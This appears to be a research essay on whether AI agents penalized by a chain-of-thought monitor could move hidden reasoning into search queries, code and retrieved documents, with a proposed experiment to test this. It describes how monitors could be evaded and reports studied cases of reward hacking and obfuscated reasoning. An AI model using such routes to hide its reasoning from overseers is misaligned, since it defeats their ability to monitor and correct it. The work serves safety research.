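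dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows only if the accuracy of attempts that use a tool (C) is higher than the accuracy of attempts that don't (D).

Their experiments fit this reasonably well. They took a small open model that can read images and gave it two tools, one that enlarges part of a picture and one that runs code. They trained three versions of it on demonstrations with one tool call, two or three calls, or at least four, then gave all three the same further training. The versions ended with accuracy between 66 and 68 per cent, but on test questions the first used tools in 75 per cent of attempts, the second in 21 per cent and the third in 5 per cent. Access to the tools made almost no difference to the first version's accuracy and lowered that of the other two by almost 3 percentage points. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on a number puzzle called Countdown raised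 a model's working tool calls from fewer than one per attempt to about one, while its accuracy improved.

With a monitor's penalty, C and D would represent average reward instead of accuracy. The penalty lowers D whenever the agent reasons openly without a tool. The agent could then keep using a mediocre tool that ordinary training would have taught it to stop using.

Whether training penalizes tool calls matters for the same reason. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that training on correct answers alone raised the number of tool-call turns by up to 65 per cent, although many of the calls were unnecessary. Adding a reward for efficiency cut tool calls by 66.7 per cent in a smaller model and 60.7 per cent in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. A developer who penalizes tool calls to save money would therefore also make work less likely to move into them.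 But a per-call penalty is the same for a query that contains a whole line of reasoning as for a request for a tide table.

The agent must also sometimes use the tool for this purpose before the penalty starts. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how much prior use is enough. They trained very small language models from scratch on puzzles such as a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The key usually works, but after it has failed a few times, the hammer is the better choice. By changing the training games, they could make the switch to the hammer as rare as they liked.

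When the switch made up 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning even cut the small probability that the models had given it by between a quarter and a half. In this kind of training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. A run that could expect about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% with about 35 groups and 90% with about 80. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had seemed out of reach.

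In the invented example, each attempt has a 0.01 × 0.85 chance of using search and succeeding. A group of eight attempts then contains at least one such success about 6.6 per cent of the time, so 35 successful groups would take roughly 530 groups, which is very little training. If the agent used search only once in 100,000 attempts, it would take about half a million groups. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because the threshold shifted with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. The hammer also had no competing strategy, whereas a successful search stands out less in a group where vague wording has already earned a good reward.

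Ordinary tool use is common in current models. Zeng and colleagues counted an average of 0.93 tool calls per problem on easy arithmetic that the models could mostly solve without help, though the rate ranged from about 0.1 for GPT-5.2 to 3 for a model trained specifically to use tools. But queries that do the hazardous part of the work may be rare. A developer could also accidentally remove the tool use from which a shift into tool calls would start. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

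Once an agent has learned to move work into tool calls, the habit may spread. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, a run usually learned to switch to the alternative for all nine test rules or for none, and one run learned to switch for a rule where it had never tried the alternative during training. Similarly, an agent that learns to use searches this way on easy topics might do the same on topics where it had never made such a search.

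Finally, work can move into a tool call only if somebody else has already done it or a program can do it. *AdaTIR* (2026) describes models that work out the logic of a problem themselves and then hand trivial arithmetic to a tool, which the paper calls cognitive offloading. This would not help a model escape a CoT monitor, because the logic stays in the chain of thought. The tool must also return a nearly finished result. If it returned a raw tide table, the school's agent would still have to make the comparison in its chain of thought, where the monitor could catch it.

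### What works against it

Feedback spillover could also remove penalized terms from the queries, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the queries. An agent that has learned not to write "tide" in its reasoning may stop typing it into the search box, and a search for "nice Fridays in June" won't find the causeway. Because the whole attempt gets a single reward, penalizing flagged reasoning also makes the query that followed it less likely in that context. Only queries that follow unflagged reasoning get the full benefit of success.

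Agents usually explain a tool call before they make it, so it is uncertain how often a good query follows clean reasoning. Hu and colleagues measured the length of this explanation in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Two versions of their model came to use tools less during training. In the attempts that still used them, the average length of the reasoning before the first call rose from 306 to 391 tokens in one version and from 266 to 385 in the other.

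The explanation before a tool call also seems to improve the answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a model had to calculate a percentage from a chart of revenue. Before calling the code tool, it mistook the revenue of one product generation for the total, so the code divided by 540 instead of 815. A version trained on demonstrations with longer explanations added up all four generations first and got the percentage right. When the researchers cut about half of the text before each call from one set of demonstrations, final accuracy fell from 67.9 to 65.9 per cent, even though they had roughly matched the total amount of such text the models saw in training.

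This could undo the advantage of search in two ways. An agent may write worse queries if it drops the explanation, which lowers S, but keeping the explanation gives the monitor something to flag, which raises F. In the invented example, if half of the searches came with an open explanation that the monitor flagged 80 per cent of the time, the overall chance of a flag would be 0.45 and search would earn 0.35, again less than vague wording.

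Training could select searches that come without an explanation. Hu and colleagues can't rule this out because they applied no penalty to the reasoning. They also measured the length of the explanations without checking whether a monitor would object to them. Enlarging the right part of a picture or writing correct code takes more preparation than typing a question, so the explanation is probably a stronger obstacle for an agent that has to write a script than for one that can look up the answer in a single search.

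## Can searches and retrieved documents do the work that written reasoning did?

An agent can move penalized work into its tool calls only if the tools can do that work. The main reason to expect difficult work to stay in the chain of thought is the necessity condition, the claim that monitoring is dependable when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this claim in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025).

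### Reasoning that computes and reasoning that rationalizes

If someone asks a model whether Paris is in France and why, it will write a few sentences of explanation. The network had the answer before it wrote the first word, so the explanation is a rationalization, and deleting it wouldn't change the answer. But to multiply two long numbers, most models need to write down partial products, read them back and add them up, so the text is part of the computation.

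According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues noticed that monitoring had previously failed on tasks the model could do without a chain of thought. In those experiments, a hint or a bias influenced the answer, but the reasoning didn't mention it. Reasoning that only rationalizes an answer can leave out anything, but if the model uses its reasoning to compute the answer, that reasoning has to contain what the next step needs.

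*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a stress test by Emmons and colleagues, who chose settings in which a model performs well only with a chain of thought. They then looked for prompts that would let the model evade the monitor and still perform well, for instance by hiding that it was reasoning about a certain topic, but the models struggled to do this. Bürger and colleagues, who criticize the necessity condition, accept that monitors did perfectly or almost perfectly in these experiments.

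But prompting a model to evade the monitor is weaker than training it to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would eventually work, because a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) can in principle hide messages in its text that no monitor can detect.

### What a tool does to the condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain why long computations have to pass through the text. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Information only moves upwards during a forward pass, so a result from the top layers can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again.

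Opaque serial depth is a measure of how much a model can do between two pieces of readable text. It is the number of simple operations in the longest chain where each operation has to wait for the one before it. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds on this depth run from 4,490 for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. The operations are single additions, multiplications and the like, so they amount to far fewer steps of what a person would call reasoning.

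Suppose the school's class has to travel home on ten connecting trains, and the agent has a timetable for each. It can't choose the next train until it knows when the previous one arrives, so a model that can't work through all ten steps in one forward pass has to write some of them down. With a journey planner, the agent sends one query and reads one arrival time. The planner carries out the ten steps, and they don't appear anywhere in the trajectory.

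The planner doesn't make the model any better at silent reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the number of tokens it is reading, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. If retrieved documents double the text, the depth rises by about 1 per cent, to 5,220.

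Sheffield and colleagues also don't count a computer that the model reaches through tool calls as part of the AI system. By their measure, an agent with a journey planner has the same depth as an agent without one, but the planner shortens the part of the task left for the agent. If that part fits into one forward pass, the agent no longer needs to write anything down, and the necessity condition stops applying. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report this depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Displacement is a good reason to have both, because the depth stays the same when work moves into a tool.

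*Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task leading models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its tests range from crosswords and sudoku to sabotage and strategic scheming. To predict whether a tool makes written reasoning unnecessary, one would have to compare this limit with the work the tool leaves to the model.

### Necessary for the task but not for the penalized part

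Bürger and colleagues argue that asking whether the chain of thought is necessary is too crude, and they distinguish four levels of necessity. A model may need the chain of thought for the task as a whole but not for what the monitor looks for. Suppose the school's agent must now give both the date of the trip and its exact total cost, which it could hardly guess, and the monitor looks for reasoning about tides.

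- At Level 0, the agent could succeed without a chain of thought, so its reasoning may be a rationalization.
- At Level 1, the agent needs a chain of thought to succeed, but may not need it for the tides. It might write out the sums for the cost and take the tides into account in a single step.
- At Level 2, the tides can't affect the answer separately from the written reasoning. They may still affect it diffusely, by slightly biasing many steps that are mainly about something else.
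- At Level 3, the agent needs at least a certain number of forward passes in a row that are mainly about the tides.

A task at one level also meets the conditions of the levels below it. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested Level 3, and hypothesize that the chain of thought becomes monitorable at this level if there are enough forward passes. However, they exclude models under direct optimization pressure from this hypothesis, and those are the models that displacement is about.

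They tested the lower levels on medical records. They counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the answer without it. To find out whether a detail such as the patient's sex affected the diagnosis, they removed it from the record and had the model try again, up to 2,000 times for each version. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it, then at least

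R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the detail. For example, if the model is right 50 per cent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't, R is 0.2. The chain of thought should then present sex as a factor in at least a fifth of the correct answers. If it does so in only 1 per cent of them, the monitorability score is 0.01 / 0.2, or 0.05 out of 1.

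In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose among ten thyroid conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never mentioned these influences in its reasoning, although nobody had penalized it for mentioning them.

These failures could still be Level 1 if the model used a detail such as the patient's sex only when it gave its answer. To check, the researchers had the model reason about a record without the detail and stopped it once it had settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the record, kept the model's internal state for the written reasoning fixed, and asked for the answer immediately. Adding the detail this late produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine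 entry. Most of the influence therefore had to pass through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

Bürger and colleagues don't know why the model leaves these details out. One harmless possibility is that it applies different normal ranges to men's and women's blood tests without saying so. They studied only benign tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters. Their method also depends on a debatable assumption about which influences are important enough for a model to mention.

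A patient's record is a document in the model's context, like a search result, so the experiment shows that information from a document can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, even when the reasoning is necessary. But the clearest failures concerned background details such as age and sex. A retrieved page that contained the central step of the model's argument might be harder to leave out of the reasoning.

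A test of necessity can miss displacement when an agent has a search engine. Suppose the school's agent has only a raw tide table for a difficult stretch of coast and needs a long written calculation to find the safe hours, which puts the tides at Level 3. If it instead finds a page that lists the safe Fridays, it can copy a date in one step, and the tides drop to Level 1. The agent still has to calculate the cost in writing, so its success rate without a chain of thought is below 1 per cent in both cases. A developer who checked only this number would conclude that nothing had changed. Inserting the page late, as Bürger and colleagues did with the patient's sex, would reveal the difference.

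### Finding a page and using it

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurement of how much reasoning a search can replace, because it separates finding documents from using them. It contains 830 difficult questions and about 100,000 documents. People verified which documents contained the evidence for each answer, an average of about six per question.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, answered 14.58 per cent of the questions when it had to find the documents with a simple word-matching search program, and 93.49 per cent when the researchers gave it the right documents. Most of the difficulty of these questions was therefore in finding the documents, and a model that had them could usually answer without a long chain of thought. GPT-4.1 can still write a few steps in its answer, so this doesn't prove that it needed no written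 reasoning.

A better search program also took over some of the work. When GPT-4.1 used one that matches meaning as well as words, its accuracy rose to 35.42 per cent and its average number of searches per question fell from 10.35 to 8.67.

Reasoning models did much better at finding the pages. GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions with the word-matching program and made about 23 searches per question. It is also a stronger model in other ways, so its reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But each question combines several clues, and the agent, not the search engine, has to decide which clue to follow first and what to search for next.

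Extra searches don't make up for bad decisions either. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test with questions about Korea, most models searched more on the questions they got wrong. Raising the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 percentage point and raised another's by 4.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses the same questions to sort agents' mistakes. It counts a wrong answer as a failure to use evidence only if the agent had already retrieved a document from which it could derive the right answer. An experimenter could sort correct answers from a penalized agent in the same way. If the agent had retrieved such a document, the document may have replaced the missing reasoning. If it hadn't, the agent must have done the reasoning elsewhere, perhaps silently or in different words.

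### Reasoning inside code

Code can replace a different kind of reasoning than searches can, because a script can work out something that nobody has published. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between search queries, which are simple requests, and code, which is directly involved in the reasoning.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models competition mathematics problems, with and without a tool that runs Python code. In their example, the model must find the smallest possible value of a quantity. It derives the answer step by step without the tool, but with the tool it tries many values and reports the smallest one it finds.

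The tool raised average accuracy from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent. The largest gain was 19.3 percentage points, for OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers then counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing from the correct solutions. The share of missing steps rose in all seven models, but only from 46.2 to 48.8 per cent on average. For models with a separate chain of thought, some of the missing steps may have appeared there.

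The effect is small partly because of the choice of problems. A language model had selected the 1,679 out of 3,472 for which code would help but wouldn't be enough. On problems that code can solve alone, it could presumably replace much more of the written reasoning. A judge that compared pairs of solutions preferred the one without the tool for five of the seven models. The exceptions were o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained the most accuracy from the tool.

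The models in this experiment skipped steps simply because they could run code; nobody had penalized their written derivations. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also moved a model back towards written reasoning by training it to use the tool's output as support for a derivation, which slightly improved its accuracy. So training can shift a model towards either written reasoning or tool use.

In ordinary use, most of the reasoning stays outside the code. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7 per cent of a set of competition problems. Its responses were typically 21,600 tokens long, while a block of code was only 137, so it would take dozens of blocks to fill half a response. However, unlike a search engine, the code tool kept variables in memory between calls, so a model could store an intermediate result and use it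 later without printing it.

Code can also contain ordinary written reasoning in comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told four models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning only in executable code, only in comments, in both, in a normal chain of thought, or not at all.

Without any written reasoning, three of the models solved 3 to 10 per cent of the problems from HMMT, a difficult student competition, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 per cent. Writing something down was close to necessary for those three, but reasoning in comments worked at least as well as a normal chain of thought in most combinations of model and test. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gemini scored 100 per cent with comments and 89 per cent with a chain of thought.

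The necessity condition implies that an agent has to write its reasoning somewhere, but the agent could write it as plain-English comments in a script inside a tool call. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought wouldn't see those comments.

Su and colleagues also limited the length of responses. At 30 per cent of the usual length, Gemini scored 43 per cent with code and zero with comments. They suggest that code still conveys a method when cut in half, unlike a sentence, which may then convey nothing. The comments may also have run out of space before the model reached an answer. Combining code and comments did worse than using one of them. With the same limit, xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 90 per cent with either and 80 per cent with both, which the researchers attribute to switching between the two. If they are right, an agent that moved only the penalized part of its reasoning into code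 would perform slightly worse as a result.

The study is limited as evidence for displacement because it covers only mathematics, the models had no search engine, and they changed where they reasoned because they were prompted to.

### Work that nobody has published

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose their problems by asking whether a tool would help solve them and whether it would be enough on its own. The same two questions help sort hazardous tasks by whether an agent can look up the answer. The examples below are harmless.

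| Kind of work | Example | What a search can return | What is left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | How hot should the oven be for rye bread? | The temperature | Reading it |
| Published procedure | How do you make rye bread? | A full recipe | Following it |
| Choosing | Which of five recipes suits this flour and this oven? | The recipes | Comparing them with what is in the kitchen |
| Combining | How can two different loaves share one oven? | Both recipes | Finding a time and temperature that suit both |
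| Troubleshooting | Why didn't this loaf rise? | A list of common causes | Working out which one applies |
| Planning against a particular overseer | How can a pupil eat the bread in class without this teacher noticing? | General advice | Predicting what this teacher will do |

An agent can look up the first two almost completely. For the others, a search returns information to reason from, but the agent still has to do the reasoning.

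*ToolLibGen* (2025) comes closest to measuring this division. It gave models libraries of ready-made tools for answering questions. The tools helped only when they contained knowledge or methods useful for the problem, and a plain code interpreter didn't reliably beat ordinary written reasoning. Problems that the library hadn't been built around were much harder, because it might not contain a suitable tool. The questions were all harmless, so applying this division to hazardous work is still an analogy.

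The boundaries aren't fixed. Combining pieces of information can be easy when they just fit together. GPT-4.1 answered nearly all of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions once it had the documents, although the evidence for each question was spread over about six of them. Combining is harder when the pieces affect each other, as two loaves in one oven do. Troubleshooting becomes a search if someone has already described the same fault on a forum.

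Running code can replace more of the written reasoning than searches and retrieved documents can, because it allows trial and error in place of understanding. Someone who has forgotten the combination to a three-digit bicycle lock can try all 1,000 possibilities instead of remembering which birthday they used. A script can do the same for any problem with a manageable number of possible answers and a quick way to check them, such as passing a coding test that an agent can run any number of times.

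If the search tool is itself a language model, it could also do the choosing and planning, but the agent would have to describe its situation in the query. For example, a request for help with a particular teacher has to include what that teacher does, so the query would reveal much of what the agent had left out of its chain of thought.

Gathering dangerous knowledge falls mostly in the first two rows of the table, while planning to cheat on a test or deceive an overseer falls in the last. A penalty on reasoning about a dangerous topic could therefore lead an agent to rely on retrieved pages for the facts instead of writing them in its reasoning, but the agent would still have to judge how to apply them in particular circumstances.

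## Has anyone tested whether penalized agents move their work into queries?

Apparently no one has tested this. A direct test would penalize an agent's chain of thought, give the agent a search engine, and check whether the penalized content appears in its queries and in the documents it retrieves. A search in late 2026, with seven queries on the preprint server arXiv and one on the wider web, found no such experiment. This limited search left out news sites and forums, where safety researchers often post early results, and AI companies may have run tests they haven't published.

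The closest experiments cover only parts of this question. Researchers have trained search agents with rewards on their queries or on the length of their reasoning, and have trained a model that had no search tool against a CoT monitor.

### A reward on each query

A search agent is more likely to answer a harmful request than the same model without search. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a benchmark of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers 16.2 per cent of the time on its own and 29.1 per cent as a search agent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, the figure rose to 32.4 per cent.

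They then trained the agent on a mix of about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harmful requests. On the harmful requests, a language model judged the final answer, which earned −1.5 if harmful and between 1 and 4 if safe, depending on how helpful it was. The agent also received a small reward for each safe query and a small penalty for each unsafe one. The reasoning before the query received no separate score.

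The query reward was tiny. Before an overall scaling, a safe first query added 0.01 and an unsafe one cost 0.035. Even so, the agent trained with it gave harmful answers to 2.2 per cent of the requests, compared with 8.9 per cent for an agent trained without it. It also changed how often the agent searched at all on these requests:

| What training rewarded | Share of harmful requests on which the agent searched |
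|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 72.8% |
| Safe and helpful answers | 41.9% |
| Safe and helpful answers, plus safe queries | 21.8% |
| Safe answers only | 15.3% |
| Safe answers, plus safe queries | 31.9% |

The same query reward halved the amount of searching in one case and doubled it in the other. Zhan and colleagues say it increased because a reward for safety alone teaches the agent to refuse without searching, while a reward for safe queries gives it a reason to search again. The effect of a reward on one channel therefore depends on what else training rewards, and a penalty on reasoning could plausibly increase or decrease searching.

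This experiment is nearly the reverse of what a test for displacement into queries needs, because it put pressure on the queries and left the reasoning free. Unsafe planning could have moved from the queries into the reasoning, but the main results don't show whether it did, since they cover only answers, queries and search rates.

### Training that changes queries without scoring them

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models of several sizes to answer questions with a search engine. The reward depended on the final answer and correct formatting, not on what the agent searched for.

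A language model then rated the safety of each query the agents sent in response to harmful requests. In ordinary use, the trained agents refused about as often as the original models. In a diagnostic condition that exposed search behaviour that refusals normally hide, the queries' safety score was up to 68.6 per cent lower than the original model's for Qwen and up to 69.6 per cent lower for Llama. Yang and colleagues think this happens because queries that closely repeat the user's request tend to find the answer, so training on correct answers favours them whatever the request is.

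They could reverse the effect with a penalty on the queries. Before training, they found a direction in the network's activations that separated harmful searches from harmless ones. During training, the reward had the same form as the school agent's:

r = T − λp

where p, in place of the monitor's flag, measures how far the activations at the start of a query point in the harmful direction, with negative values counted as zero. Within 200 training steps, the safety of the queries was back at the original level, with little loss of accuracy. The agents kept searching but changed what they asked, for instance by looking up the consequences of an act instead of how to do it.

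In one variant, the researchers trained only on harmful requests and gave no reward for answers. The agent then either stopped searching or sent the single word "query" to the search engine. It kept writing useful queries under the penalty only when the task rewarded them. This matters for whether agents move their work into queries, because a penalty on reasoning would leave the task's reward for good queries in place.

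Yang and colleagues also replaced the harmful direction with a random one, and the safety of the queries didn't recover. This check is less informative than it looks because none of the 30,016 training queries pointed in the random direction, so the agent was never penalized. An equally strong penalty on something irrelevant might still have changed the queries. They trained each of their 16 configurations only once, although the results agree across them.

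### Pressure that reaches the reasoning

In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered more of the trajectory. They collected trajectories that ended in harmful answers, found the first step where the risk appeared, and trained the agent to prefer a safer step at that point. The risky step could involve reasoning, a query or the answer. They trained on pairs of preferred and rejected steps rather than using reinforcement learning with a monitor's verdict in the reward.

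The agent's average number of steps fell from 4.99 to 2.58 on one benchmark and also fell on the other two. Across all three, harmful answers dropped from 52.1 to 18.0 per cent. The agent therefore didn't respond to pressure on its reasoning by searching more. But the training also discouraged risky queries, so moving harmful work into them wouldn't have avoided the penalty. The experiment can't show what would happen if queries were unpenalized, because it didn't include an agent penalized only for its reasoning.

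*Lucy* (2025) describes a small search agent trained with a penalty that applied only to its reasoning. Its reward was highest when a stretch of reasoning was around 35 tokens long, and fell for longer ones. The penalty depends only on length, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a particular topic. Longer or more specific queries might still suggest that some of the reasoning had moved into them. But training also rewarded the agent for opening more documents per search, so it would be hard to tell which reward had changed the queries.

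Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, penalized the content of the reasoning, but their model had no search tool. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems whose scoring wrongly accepted any negative number. A monitor read the chain of thought for signs that the model was exploiting this flaw. The model learned to write working that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw, much as Baker and colleagues' coding agent did. An extra reward for reasoning that makes the final answer more predictable reduced this behaviour.

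The accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic could serve as a natural experiment only if someone compared the affected models, which use tools, with otherwise identical models that had no such grading. Later models may not be unaffected either. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that if a developer uses an affected model to start off a new model's reasoning, the new model could inherit some of the obfuscation.

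### A test with a harmless topic

A proper test has to vary only the penalty. Such comparisons are rare even in ordinary research on search agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that none of the established training methods it reviews was designed to isolate the effect of the reward. The one comparison it mentions was a side experiment with a single training run.

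An experiment could use a harmless topic like tides. Skaf and colleagues warn that a model penalized for something trivial, such as swearing in its reasoning, might learn a more general habit of obfuscation. If so, we could learn something about dangerous topics from the experiment without training an agent on them.

The agent would plan school trips to invented islands, so it couldn't know the answers from memory. Each task would include a raw tide table, the bus times and a choice of 30 dates, only one of which works, so a guess would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The search engine would cover a fixed collection of pages, some with tide tables and others with a finished list of safe dates. The task has to include the tide table because an agent without search could otherwise only guess.

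The experiment would vary whether training penalizes reasoning about tides and whether the agent has a search engine, which gives four groups of training runs. All four would start from the same model, which already knows how to search on other topics, because an agent that never tries a search can't learn to rely on it.

The arm with search and no penalty shows how much the agent's searching would have changed anyway. Comparing the penalized agent with itself before training would not show this, because searching can change a great deal without any penalty on reasoning. Training on correct answers made Zeng and colleagues' models call tools more often. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of agents that examine images, tool use instead fell towards zero while accuracy improved. With a bonus for using a tool, the share of attempts that used one rose from about 20 per cent to 100.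 *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) studied agents that search with text and images. Multiplying the reward by 0.9 whenever the agent used a tool made it search too little on questions that needed it, while a reward for individual steps made it search on nearly every question.

In a fifth arm, the agent would have search, and the monitor would read its queries as well as its reasoning. In a precedent, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language model judge receives the question, the type of tool and the text sent to the tool, and the agent loses reward for each call the judge considers unnecessary. If queries about tides became common when the monitor read only the reasoning, but not when it read both, the likely cause would be that the queries had gone unmonitored.

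A control penalty on something irrelevant, such as packed lunches, would also be useful. At the start of training, the agent would have to trigger this penalty about as often as the one on tides to avoid the problem with Yang and colleagues' random direction.

### What to measure

The experimenter would record how often each agent finds the right date and whether tides come up in its reasoning, its queries, the retrieved pages and its answer. The experimenter should count queries for raw data, such as "tide times June", separately from queries for the finished comparison, such as "which dates can you cross between 9.30 and 14.00". A judge should also read all the queries in a trajectory together, because an agent might split the comparison into several questions that look unrelated to tides.

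That judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the penalty. Zhan and colleagues used the same language model to reward their agent and to test it afterwards. On their most difficult set of requests, it found harmful answers in 1.9 per cent of cases. When Shen and colleagues tested the same training method with a different judge, they got 23.4 per cent. The two groups' figures for the untrained agent were close, at 83.9 and 86.8 per cent respectively. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but one would expect this gap if the agent had partly learned to satisfy one particular judge.

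A simple calculation shows whether search protects the agent from the cost of the penalty. Let S be the success rate in each arm, and compute

D = (S with penalty − S without penalty, when search is on) − (the same difference when search is off)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty lowers success from 90 to 40 per cent without search, but only from 92 to 85 per cent with it. D is then −7 − (−50), or 43 percentage points, which means search has made up for most of the loss.

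But D alone can't settle the question, because the agent without search may learn to describe tides in code words and lose almost nothing. D would then be close to zero even if the agent with search had moved all of its work into queries.

### Swapping the pages

More queries about tides would not prove that the agent used the results. Zhan and colleagues found that, across their agents, harmful answers were much more common when the agent had sent unsafe queries. But when they blocked every search with an unsafe query, harmful answers from the agent trained only on correct answers fell just from 32.4 to 30.5 per cent on one benchmark and from 36.3 to 31.1 per cent on another. Most of those answers evidently didn't depend on the blocked searches.

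Blocking also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it may go back to reasoning openly or repeat the search. A cleaner test is to replace the page's list of safe dates with one that looks the same but gives a false date. If the agent then answers with the false date, it was relying on the page, but if it still gives the right date, it must have worked that out from the tide table in the task.

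The reward that Anwar and colleagues used suggests a finer measure. They compare how probable an output is after the model's own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the same problem:

Î = log P(output after its own reasoning) − log(average P over the 16 attempts)

An experimenter could use retrieved pages in place of reasoning and ask for the answer immediately after each one. If a date has a probability of 0.8 after the page the agent found and 0.1 after each of 15 other pages, the average is about 0.14 and Î is about 1.7. If the probability is 0.8 after every page, Î is zero and the page made no difference. Î would also be zero if all 16 attempts had retrieved the same page, so the experimenter would have to swap in some different pages.

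With these measures, the four possible outcomes for a penalized agent look different from one another:

| Outcome | Success under the penalty | Queries, compared with the unpenalized agent | After a swapped page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives up the work | Falls, with or without search | No more requests for the finished comparison | Still mostly wrong, with no pull towards the false date |
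| The agent works silently | Holds, with or without search | No more requests for the finished comparison | Still right |
| The agent rewords the work | Holds, with or without search | No more requests for the finished comparison | Still right, but wrong if the experimenter alters its reasoning |
| The agent moves the work into tool calls | Holds with search | More requests for the finished comparison | Gives the false date |

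Silent work and rewording differ only in the last column. To tell them apart, the experimenter would write the start of the agent's reasoning, as Skaf and colleagues did with the coin, and see whether a misleading start leads to a wrong answer. The comparison of tides and buses should also be hard enough that the original model fails when it can't write anything down, which makes silent work less likely.

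Real agents will probably mix these strategies. An agent might ask for the finished comparison in a third of its attempts and use code words in the rest, so the experimenter should apply the swap to each attempt with such a query and report the share of answers that change.

### How many runs

Suppose that 10 per cent of trajectories contain a query about tides without the penalty and 15 per cent with it. The usual formula for the number of trajectories needed in each arm is

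n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.15, and p̄ is their average, 0.125. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80 per cent. The result is (0.917 + 0.393)² / 0.0025, or about 686 trajectories per arm.

An agent can produce 686 trajectories quickly, but the formula assumes that they are independent, and trajectories from one training run all come from the same network. If that network happened to discover a useful kind of search early in training, the habit will appear throughout its trajectories. Another run might never discover it, as happened with the codes in Skaf and colleagues' coin task.

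Suppose that the share of trajectories with tide queries varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms would have a standard deviation of at least 4.2 points, however many trajectories the experimenter collected, so a rise of 5 points could easily be chance. To detect a 5-point rise 80 per cent of the time, the experimenter would need about 14 runs per arm with 100 trajectories each, or about 8 runs per arm with 1,000 each. With five arms, the second option takes about 40 runs. Yang and colleagues trained 16 configurations, so 40 runs would be a large but not absurd experiment for a small model.

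Eight runs would also help if displacement is all-or-nothing in each run. If it occurs in a third of runs, a single run has a two-in-three chance of missing it, while the chance that all eight miss it is only about 4 per cent. The experimenter should then report each run separately, because an average of 15 per cent could come from seven agents that stayed at 10 per cent and one that reached 50.

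## Have working models been seen to reason inside tool calls?

Without a controlled experiment, the best evidence is what models do in ordinary use. Observers have occasionally found models reasoning inside tool calls, but none traced this to a penalty. In models whose reasoning has come under pressure, or has become less informative for other reasons, the evidence mostly suggests that they work without writing out their reasoning, though few people seem to have checked the tool calls.

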